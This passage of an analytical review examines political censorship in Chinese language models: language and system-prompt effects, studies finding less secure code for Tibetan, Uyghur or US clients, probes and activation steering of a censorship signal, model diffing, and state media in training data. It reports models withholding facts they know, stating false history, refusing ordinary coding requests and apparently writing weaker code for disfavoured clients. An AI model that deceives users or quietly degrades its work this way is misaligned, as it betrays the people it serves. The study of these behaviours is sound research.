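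This second test is less convincing. V3 received only the reasoning, without the original question, and may have reviewed it instead of answering. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "objective", along with "suggestion" and "improve" for events, which would all be natural in a review. V3 is also a separate model with its own controls. The relevance score is more informative because R1 wrote both the reasoning and the answer with the same weights.

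R1 instead skipped its reasoning on the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected. It therefore seems to follow at least two patterns. On some subjects it gives a stock answer immediately, and on others it reasons through relevant material but omits it from the answer. Filters on DeepSeek's API could explain the 12 blocks, but they probably did not cause the 72 omissions, because the filters that researchers have documented withhold text rather than rewrite it.

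### The language of the question

The broadest recent comparison is Ozerov's October 2026 analysis for Vals AI, which put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Most models were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Answers in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in Simplified Chinese.

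Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones, while Yang and colleagues concluded that language had roughly the same effect on both groups. The disagreement may come partly from how the effect is measured. In the image study, official framing rose from 7.1 per cent in English to 18.7 per cent in Chinese for the Chinese models, and from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent for the others. The increase for the Chinese models is larger in percentage points (11.6 against 4.8) but smaller as a ratio (2.6 times against 4 times). A user is more likely to notice the difference in points, but the image study used logistic regression, which measures the effect in a way that is closer to the ratio.

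Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's English prompts about China accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship and slanted many of its other answers. Its weights therefore contained the relevant facts, and a test in English alone would have missed the control. The two Qwen3.5 models gave slanted answers in English too, so English-speaking users cannot assume that the problem is confined to Chinese.

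### Country of deployment and use as an agent

Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question as a clue to the kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a system prompt (a standing instruction that a user does not normally see) stating that the model was deployed inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt named mainland China instead of the United States. Mentioning the United States generally reduced the lean towards China.

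A business that builds on a Chinese model could therefore change the model's political answers with one line in the system prompt, perhaps unintentionally. The effect also complicates comparisons between a model and its derivatives. If a Japanese derivative comes with a system prompt that mentions Japan, its answers could differ from its parent's even if fine-tuning left the political controls untouched. Researchers need to give both models the same system prompt to rule this out.

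Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside two harnesses, Pi and one from DeepSeek. A harness is software that lets a model work as an agent, for example by reading files and running code. In the harnesses, the models typically refused less often, endorsed official positions less often and showed less overall lean. The technical instructions that a harness adds around the question may act as another clue about the setting, though Ozerov's comparison does not establish the cause. Results from a chat window may therefore overstate the slant of the same model's answers in a coding tool.

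"Decision models" return a quick choice or a probability rather than a written answer, for uses such as sorting documents. Ozerov found that several of them assigned high probabilities to some positions favourable to China. A user who sees only the resulting category has no wording to check for slant.

### Differences between developers

Chinese models varied widely in Ozerov's comparison. When he asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. His overall chart, which appears to run from most to least favourable to China, begins with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and four of the ten Chinese models shown are below South Korea's Solar Pro 4. Exact positions depend on how the chart scores refusals.

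DeepSeek does not fit the pattern that Frank described for Qwen. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, rarely produced a hard block in the 646-topic audit. The two studies used different questions, so they do not prove that DeepSeek has moved towards refusal. They are still a reason not to treat the change in Qwen as a trend across the Chinese industry.

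### Non-Chinese models that repeat official positions

Ozerov found that some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat official Chinese narratives. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Frank's human coders found official framing in 9 per cent of the Chinese-language answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

An official-sounding answer from a derivative therefore does not prove that the model inherited its slant from a Chinese parent. The unrelated control model also has to answer in the same language as the derivative, because comparing the derivative's Chinese answers with the control's English answers would overstate how much of the slant was inherited.

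Non-Chinese models also refuse some requests about Chinese leaders. In a test that Fortune described, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for political flyers involving Xi Jinping, all five about the king of Thailand and all five about the king of Cambodia. It complied with every request about Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. One refusal about Xi included a warning that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests about Xi, and its reasoning about the two kings usually cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. These models seem to respond to local limits on speech in several countries, so a researcher who compared China with only one democracy could mistake this pattern for a rule specific to China.

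*Model Audit*, which compares how favourably models describe governments and leaders in different languages, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of its prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5 per cent. Under the original method, a refusal in one language usually lost to a full answer in the other, so it could look like a less favourable opinion. The audit dropped every prompt that a model had refused in either language. This prevents refusals from being mistaken for opinions, but it also removes prompts on which the model may be most tightly controlled.

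## Effects on coding and other ordinary tasks

People mostly use Chinese models for work such as coding, translating and drafting documents, where politics comes up only in passing. Service filters can disrupt this work, as when DeepSeek's API rejected questions about Kweichow Moutai's accounts. It is harder to tell whether the political training in the weights also changes the quality or wording of the models' output.

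### Official terms for Taiwan

In his analysis for Vals AI, Ozerov gave models tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. He warns that such wording can end up in a user's work if nobody reviews the output.

An American model does this too, so the wording alone is not evidence of Chinese political training. ISO 3166, the standard list of country codes behind many online address forms, uses the name "Taiwan (Province of China)", so a model could learn the phrase from ordinary websites outside China.

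### Political words in coding prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the first large test of political effects on code. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its weights, without DeepSeek's filters, and gave it 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described R1 as an assistant that generates code, and most versions of the prompt added a client or setting, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, which produced 30,250 answers per model. A judge model scored how vulnerable the code was, and its scores agreed with a human's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

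R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt named no client or place, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the published figures give 43 per cent.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the second prompt adds an industrial control system as well as Tibet. A fairer baseline would be the same system with no location, which CrowdStrike also tested but does not report separately. The choice of example also matters, because with 250 answers per version of the prompt, the highest rate among the 121 versions would reach about 25 per cent by chance even if all had a true rate of 19 per cent. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.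 That is better evidence than one extreme result, but the company gives no rates for these terms, or for Western models given the same terms.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community centre. The site looked complete, with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but R1 had built no login control, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws, with 35 per cent storing passwords insecurely. Versions for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites R1 built for either group.

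The effect on refusals is much clearer. R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike found a similar pattern, often stronger, in one of the Llama models distilled from R1, but gave no figures for that model.

### Code for the US government

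The consulting firm Booz Allen, which works for the US government, tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. It reports in *What's in America's Code?* that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said it was for a US federal agency. The increase was 130 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 20 and 5 per cent for the other two. The code from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was no more vulnerable with that prompt, while Claude's apparently improved by 18 per cent.

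Claude's 18 per cent change may reflect greater care for a government client, or it may be random variation. If it is random, the increases of 5 and 20 per cent could be too. The 130 per cent increase is harder to attribute to chance, though Booz Allen gives no margin of error for it. The firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, mainly because models refused many requests. That is an average of about eight scored answers for each combination of model and client description, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times.

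Booz Allen also wrote ten pairs of coding requests as if from US agencies, with one request in each pair about China and the other about Russia. In one pair, it asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. The firm says the Chinese models refused every request about China and complied with every one about Russia. Its chart of refusals on similar tasks doesn't fully support this, since no rate there exceeds 80 per cent. A smaller gap would still show that political refusals extend to requests for software.

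### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models, attacked the finished software directly, so it did not need a judge. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company ran the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder from its weights and repeatedly had it build the same web service, changing only the phrase that named the client. The service lets users log in and store a secret. The task and the attacks came from BaxBench, a public benchmark for code security.

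Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, and separately counted apps that let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets. These leaks usually happened because the app didn't check that the secret belonged to the person requesting it. Hirundo built 190 apps for each client in the main test. The neutral group combined two sets of 190, one with no client named and one for a football fan club. In a further test, Hirundo told the model to follow good security practice and built 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for the neutral group.

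Luria emphasises the relative increases. The absolute rates below come from two 2026 sources, anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* and Antipov's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. The intervals use the standard formula for the difference between two rates.

| Comparison | Rates (per cent) | Relative increase (per cent) | 95 per cent interval for the gap (points) |
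|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US against Chinese defence contractor | 70 against 59 | 19 | 1 to 21 |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group against neutral | 47 against 37 | 28 | 1 to 19 |
| Hackable, with security instruction: US defence contractor against neutral | 74 against 59 | 27 | 2 to 28 |

All three gaps are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but not by much. Their p-values are between about 0.018 and 0.03, and a strict correction for three comparisons would require a value below about 0.017. All three gaps are in the direction Hirundo expected, which counts in its favour.

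The results cover one small model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. The average gap across coding tasks is therefore probably smaller than the one reported. The estimate for this task is fair if the company built new apps after choosing the task, but it is probably too high if the company reused apps from the trial.

Many of the apps were also unfinished. BaxBench normally scores only apps that pass a full check of their functions, but Hirundo dropped this requirement because it would have excluded most of the model's apps. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using the model's code needs other safeguards. Ordinary code scanners may not be enough. When Hirundo ran one on 1,840 apps, it flagged two, while the BaxBench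 attacks succeeded against 1,144 of them.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's pro-Beijing tendencies and repeated the test. The three gaps changed to 1, −4 and 1 points. Luria presents this as proof that the original gaps came from the weights and that removing the political alignment fixes them. The original test had already established the first claim, because Hirundo ran the weights without a filter, as CrowdStrike had done earlier with R1.

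The evidence for the second part is weaker than it looks. The gap between the US and Chinese contractors shrank by 10 points, with a standard error of about 7. With the security instruction, the gap shrank by 14 points, with a standard error of about 10. Only the change for the Hong Kong group, 14 points with a standard error of 6, is larger than chance would easily produce. The alteration also seems to have made code safer for neutral clients. With the security instruction, the share of their code that was hackable fell from 59 to 48 per cent, so the alteration may have changed how the model codes in general. anoni.net adds that the altered model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral client.

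### Replication and commercial interests

All three companies have something to gain from these findings. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, Booz Allen sells technology and security services to the US government, and Hirundo sells the kind of alteration that it says closed the gaps. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though the results may still be right.

By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's test and no response from the Qwen team. Antipov reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. Both reports can be true if the check re-examined the results without repeating the test.

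The three tests only partly support one another. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for American clients, but the increases they reported, 130 and 19 per cent, are based on different measures and different comparison clients. CrowdStrike tested another developer's model, and its results mostly concern groups other than American clients.

### Possible explanations

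A developer could have deliberately trained its model to write weaker code for certain clients. FDD, a Washington think tank, raised this possibility in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), in response to CrowdStrike's results. Deliberate sabotage should produce software that works well enough for the target to use, with flaws that are hard to notice and much rarer in code for other clients. The missing ownership checks in Hirundo's test were hard for a scanner to find, but they were also common in apps for neutral clients. R1's behaviour fits sabotage even less well, because it openly refused almost half the requests for Falun Gong, and one program it wrote for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid code.

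CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training is unlikely. Booz Allen says in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo says its experiment can't determine intent.

CrowdStrike suggests instead that the weaker code is a side effect of political training. A model that has learned to treat "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" as negative may behave worse in general when those words appear. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic causes bad behaviour on unrelated ones. If so, the effect should be strongest for the groups the training treats most negatively, and should also appear outside coding, such as in translations. Western models might also write worse code for the Islamic State, which their training presumably treats as negative. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both named the Islamic State as a client in some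 of their test prompts, so they may already have the data to check this.

A side effect of censorship would explain CrowdStrike's findings on persecuted groups better than the result for a US defence contractor, which is a less obvious target of domestic censorship. Reluctance to do military work might explain the contractor result. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5's reasoning included a rule against military assistance, but the model still wrote code, which relied on six software packages that didn't exist. However, a general reluctance should affect Chinese contractors as well, and Hirundo found a gap between the two countries' contractors.

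The differences may also have nothing to do with politics. A language model's output can change with small changes in wording, so any two client descriptions may lead to different rates of vulnerable code. If this explains the differences, the rates for neutral clients, such as a bakery in Lyon and a dentist in Toronto, should differ from each other about as much as the rates for political ones do, and the direction of the gaps should vary from task to task.

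Building more apps with the same two phrases would not settle this, because it would only measure the difference between those phrases more precisely. Suppose the effects of harmless descriptions on the rate have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two of them would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a gap of 11 points or more would occur in about one in eight comparisons, even with unlimited runs. Hirundo used only two neutral descriptions and combined their results, which hides how much they differed.

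A side effect of training is the most plausible explanation for R1's behavior, mainly because its refusals for Falun Gong show that a client's name can strongly affect its work. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could still explain much of Hirundo's result for Qwen3-Coder. A test with dozens of harmless clients and dozens of politically sensitive ones, across many tasks, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

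## How the controls work inside the model and where they come from

A Chinese model may give a false account of Tiananmen because it never learned the facts, or because post-training made it unlikely to state them. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can't supply facts the model never learned, but it could disrupt a tendency to omit facts it has learned.

### Facts that the models usually withhold

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. They wanted to study honesty in models that give false answers without any researcher having trained them to. To find suitable questions, they had Qwen3-32B answer 960 and kept those with the least accurate answers. For the reference facts, they took statements that recurred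 in repeated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had a Google model check them, which left more than 1,500. Each model then answered every question ten times, and a judge model recorded which facts the answers stated or contradicted. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Facts stated in an average answer | Facts stated across ten answers | Answers that contradict a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
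| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 98 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 69 | 37 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 26 | 45 | 18 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored high partly because it supplied the facts used for scoring. The Qwen models gave many false answers but also some correct ones to the same questions. For more than two-thirds of the facts, Qwen3-32B stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it across its ten answers.

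The researchers then fine-tuned both Qwen models on general examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics, such as an assistant admitting that its previous reply was deceptive. The share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B stated across ten answers rose from 26 to 73 per cent, and the share it mostly contradicted fell from 44 to 20 per cent. The larger model improved less, stating 77 per cent of the facts, up from 69. The training examples contained none of the facts, so the models must already have learned them. The facts also could not have come from a Western model through its writing style or hints in its text, because examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples written by Western ones.

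Fine-tuning did not make the answers fully reliable. Even after it, 37 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers contradicted at least one fact.

Much larger models also omit facts that they can produce. Changing only the prompt raised the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1-0528 included across ten answers from 26 to 92 per cent. The share rose from 41 to 92 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40 to about 80 per cent for the largest Qwen3.5 model.

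The Qwen models tested by Casademunt and colleagues could usually tell their own false answers from their true ones, which suggests that they had not simply learned the official account as the truth and occasionally produced a different one. The researchers showed each model its own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers passed, for which random guessing gives 50 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B 83.2 per cent, compared with 91.8 and 96.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini on the same answers. A model that had simply learned the official account as the truth should have passed most of the answers that repeated it.

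Asking a model directly whether its last reply contained errors worked less well. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75 per cent and Qwen3-VL-8B's to 34 per cent. The second score is worse than guessing because the model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

These results apply best to famous subjects, and a model may still lack information about a minor dissident. The researchers sought questions about well-known events and people, and preferred questions that a model sometimes answered correctly to ones it always refused.

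### Recognising a political question

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes in three steps how a model comes to use or withhold facts stored in its weights. The model detects that a prompt concerns a sensitive subject, selects a kind of response (an accurate answer, a refusal or the official account), and writes the text. Frank calls the second step routing. He uses the three steps to organise his results and did not observe them as separate parts of the model.

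He used linear probes to study detection. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt by whether the total is above or below a threshold. The researcher sets the weights using labelled examples. If the probe then classifies new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about the label.

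Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, half about sensitive Chinese subjects and half about matched subjects elsewhere. The probes separated the two halves perfectly in all nine models. Probes trained to separate food from technology were also perfect, as were probes trained on political prompts with randomly shuffled labels, which had no real pattern to learn.

This happens because a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights has far more than it needs to fit 48 examples. A straight line can split any three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always do the same for 48 points. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence of how a model represents politics.

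In a better test, Frank trained each probe on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 91.7 to 100 per cent across eight models, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent in a similar test. The models' activations therefore seem to contain a general signal that a subject is politically sensitive in China.

The exact figures are less certain. Frank selected the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Across a range of layers fixed in advance, GLM-4 averaged 79 per cent, compared with 95 per cent at its best layer. Two of the six subjects had only two test prompts each. His list of prompts by subject also adds up to 24 instead of 48, so the test may have used less data than it appears.

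A model can detect political subjects without censoring them. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 97.9 per cent on unseen subjects, the same as Qwen3-8B, but it seldom gives the official account. GLM-4's activations also contain the signal, yet human coders found most of its Chinese answers accurate. Frank's clearest example is Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. It detected political subjects but refused none of his English prompts and only 6 per cent of the Chinese ones. He concludes that its developer never added a rule for acting on the signal. That conclusion is too strong, because he reported no slant scores for Yi and excluded it from his main results over data problems.

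### Suppressing the political signal

A signal can be present in a model without affecting what it writes, so Frank tested for an effect. He measured the average difference in activations between political prompts and matched ones, then suppressed that difference while the model answered. In three models (GLM-4, the small DeepSeek model distilled from R1, and Phi-4-mini), the answers were mostly accurate or partly factual. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of change produced false accounts of history.

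The evidence for the three models is weaker than Frank's summary suggests. Human coders classed 20 of 32 answers as accurate or partly factual before the political signal was suppressed, and 24 of 32 afterwards. The increase is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11.5 if the two sets are independent. Suppressing a different signal, associated with harmful requests, gave 25 of 32. Frank also reports that suppressing the political signal removed every refusal, while suppressing unrelated signals, such as formality, did not. This is better evidence that the political signal affects behaviour, but the three models had refused only ten of 144 prompts to begin with.

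Qwen3-8B did much worse. Of its 96 answers, 39 per cent described the wrong event, another 20 per cent gave the wrong date, and only 1 per cent were accurate. One answer described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another described Waterloo instead of Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Frank classes 72 per cent of the answers as invented history, which seems to include vague answers that strayed entirely from the subject.

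He suggests this happens because Qwen3-8B stores its political warning together with its knowledge of the events, so suppressing one damages the other. General damage to the model may also have contributed, since some of the 96 answers came from very strong interventions and 19 per cent were garbled. But it can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing the harmful-request signal garbled almost as many answers and never produced the wrong event.

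Political control also seems to be partly separate from ordinary safety training. In Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and Yi, the political signal was almost unrelated to the harmful-request signal. In GLM-4 the two were nearly identical when Frank used one set of political prompts and only loosely related when he used a broader set. A developer who makes a derivative less cautious about violence or medicine may therefore leave its political controls in place. But Frank also found that suppressing Qwen3-8B's harmful-request signal weakened its political censorship.

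### A small trigger and many later parts

In a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn detection into refusal. He examined the model's 1,152 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. After two rounds of screening, he swapped the activity of each of ten heads between a sensitive prompt and a matched prompt and measured how the likelihood of an ordinary answer changed.

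One head near the middle of the network, just after the layers where the political signal forms, focuses on the sensitive word in the prompt, such as the name of an event. Exchanging its activity closed only 1.1 per cent of the gap between the two prompts, but none of 10,000 random comparisons gave as strong a result. When Frank disabled this head, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal. He concludes that a small trigger starts the refusal process and many later parts strengthen it.

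The censorship is not necessarily contained in one component. In a test on harmful requests, Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 after Frank disabled its trigger, but only eight after he altered ten attention heads spread across several layers. He did not run the equivalent human-scored test on Qwen's political refusals.

The follow-up also shows how narrow those refusals are. Frank gave Qwen3-8B 120 prompts in 15 political categories. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. When he weakened the political signal, refusals about Tiananmen declined gradually to zero. When he strengthened it, the model began refusing prompts on other subjects, and the strength needed varied by subject.

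Frank checked only the refusal count against human labels, so the three-step account is much better supported for refusals than for slanted answers. Qwen3-8B censors mostly by slanting its answers, and nobody has traced that process in the same detail.

### Changes made in post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can show which training stage created a control. But post-training changes how the model handles every prompt, so a simple comparison finds differences everywhere. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first removed the ordinary differences by training a copy of Qwen2.5's base model to reproduce the assistant's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday chat prompts. They then compared this copy with the assistant on 518 groups of ten prompts each. Where a large difference remained, the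 assistant was doing something the copy had not learned from everyday chat.

Of the 518 groups, politically sensitive Chinese subjects showed the largest remaining difference. Their average was four to five standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. In the same comparison with Meta's Llama 2, those subjects fell below the average. This shows that the difference is specific to Qwen and suggests that it comes from post-training. An early DeepSeek model showed a weaker effect of one to two standard deviations.

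Haselhorst and colleagues say that this can't establish intent. Any post-training that handled Chinese politics in an unusual way could leave such a trace, including training on many accurate answers about China. The effect was also weaker than for the backdoors they tested, which are hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model to appear under a chosen condition. The backdoors scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations on one of the measures. The comparison also can't detect anything that the base model and the assistant share, such as any slant that both got from pretraining.

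Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, assistants from different companies. They trained a separate network to describe both models' activations as combinations of features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a subject or a kind of behaviour. They reserved some features for each model alone. In every training run, the features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

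Strengthening this feature made Qwen's answers read like propaganda, while weakening it made an answer about Tiananmen more truthful. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama. Weakening the feature in Qwen did not produce the false history that Frank saw in the same model, perhaps because his signal included the subject of the prompt as well as the attitude towards it. This comparison is tentative because Jiralerspong and Bricken scored answers to 30 prompts for political alignment and coherence, not historical accuracy.

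Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The feature could have come from Qwen's weights, from R1's text or from both. They make no claim about where any of the features came from. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama in most runs, which suggests that a national slant can arise without a government's rules on model output.

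### State media in the training text

Pretraining could also create a slant, because much of the Chinese-language internet repeats official accounts. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much of this text reaches training data. They collected about 730,000 articles that followed government scripts or appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for teaching Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages from these articles.

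About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the name. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

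To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English. They chose this model because it had been trained on little Chinese text. When questions were in Chinese, a judge rated the answers of a model trained on 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media had a smaller effect, and a random sample of other Chinese web text had the smallest. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer described China as a democracy and not an autocracy, while the original model's answer had described it as autocratic.

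The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text, and weaker in Korean.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 per cent. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Chinese text that the state has not influenced may also be more favourable to China than English text, which could explain some of the difference.

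Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, reduced this problem by asking American models questions in simplified and traditional characters, two ways of writing Chinese. The wording and grammar were the same in both, so translation could not affect the answers.

Every model showed some sign of what the researchers call censorship bias. When asked in simplified characters to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote about music, dance and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide. Ahmed and colleagues think the models learned this difference from censored text. They found pages from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media sites in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. But a model could also use the characters to guess where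 a reader lives and answer accordingly, so censored text may not be the only cause.

### Weighing the two origins

Training text can explain some of the slant, but it explains most refusals poorly. The American models that Pan and Xu tested rarely refused political questions in Chinese, although their training data probably included a good deal of Chinese state media. The comparison with Chinese models is imperfect because Chinese developers train on more Chinese text and filter it under domestic rules.

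Post-training probably causes most of the refusals, and the comparison of Qwen2.5's base and assistant versions supports this. The honesty results suggest post-training also causes much of the slant, because a model that had learned only the official account in pretraining could not have supplied the missing facts after fine-tuning on unrelated examples. Pretraining probably still makes the official account easier to produce, especially in Chinese, and post-training can then favour it over other accounts the model has learned.

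### Predictions for derivatives

The two origins, along with the possibility that some facts are simply missing, lead to different predictions for a derivative:

| Origin of the behaviour | Derivative of the assistant | Derivative of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Inherits it, but further training may weaken it | Should mostly lack it |
| Slanted pretraining text | Inherits the slant, most strongly in Chinese | Inherits the same slant |
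| Facts missing from pretraining | Stays ignorant unless new text supplies them | Stays ignorant in the same way |

If post-training is the main source of refusals, a company that builds its own assistant from a Qwen base model should inherit few of them, unless Alibaba also included assistant-style examples in pretraining, and a company that starts from Qwen's assistant should inherit many more. The cleanest test would be to give a base model and the assistant built from it the same further training and compare the results.

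Fine-tuning could weaken a model's controls even if the new examples have nothing to do with China. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made the Qwen models more truthful. This fine-tuning may have partly undone the censorship training, or following ordinary instructions may itself encourage honest answers. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less truthful. Both results seem to come from the ten questions the researchers used to tune their methods, so they are only weak evidence about commercial derivatives.

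If fine-tuning removes refusals, it will probably do so unevenly. Qwen3-8B refused questions about Tiananmen far more consistently than questions on other subjects, so those refusals may survive training that removes the rest. Many parts of the model contribute to refusal, so moderate fine-tuning should also make refusals less frequent before it eliminates them.

A slant learned in pretraining should be harder to remove by accident. In the Llama experiment, the slant remained after standard post-training in English. Its spread to Japanese also suggests that a Japanese derivative of Qwen could repeat official Chinese accounts in Japanese, whichever version its developer started from. But a few thousand articles were enough to create the slant in a model trained on little Chinese text, so training on a large amount of independent Japanese news might reduce it. The same quantity would probably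 have less effect on Qwen, which was trained on far more Chinese text.

Training a student model only on a Chinese model's text does not give it the teacher's trigger or political signal, and the student may have already learned the facts in its own pretraining. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, but left it out because it gave false answers much less often than R1.

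## Models fine-tuned for other languages and purposes

When a company fine-tunes Qwen to write better Japanese or summarise medical records, any change to the model's political controls is a side effect.

### Why unrelated training can leave a control in place

In each training step, software measures how badly the model predicts an example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For an example e, the weights change by −η∇L(e). Here L(e) is the error, ∇L(e) lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If z(x) is the model's tendency to refuse a political question x, one step changes that tendency by approximately:

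Δz(x) = −η ∇z(x) · ∇L(e)

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the weights that matter for a medical summary have little influence on a refusal about Tiananmen, or if their effects cancel out, the total is close to zero and the model still refuses. Only training on a frank answer about Tiananmen, or something similar, would directly make the refusal less likely.

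The total is rarely exactly zero, and small effects can build up over thousands of steps. They also affect some questions more than others. If z is the log-odds of refusal, the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^−z). When z falls by 1, that probability falls from 95 to 87 per cent for a question the model almost always refuses, but from 50 to 27 per cent for one it refuses half the time. The same unrelated training can therefore remove many borderline refusals and barely affect the firm ones.

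### What each kind of training disturbs

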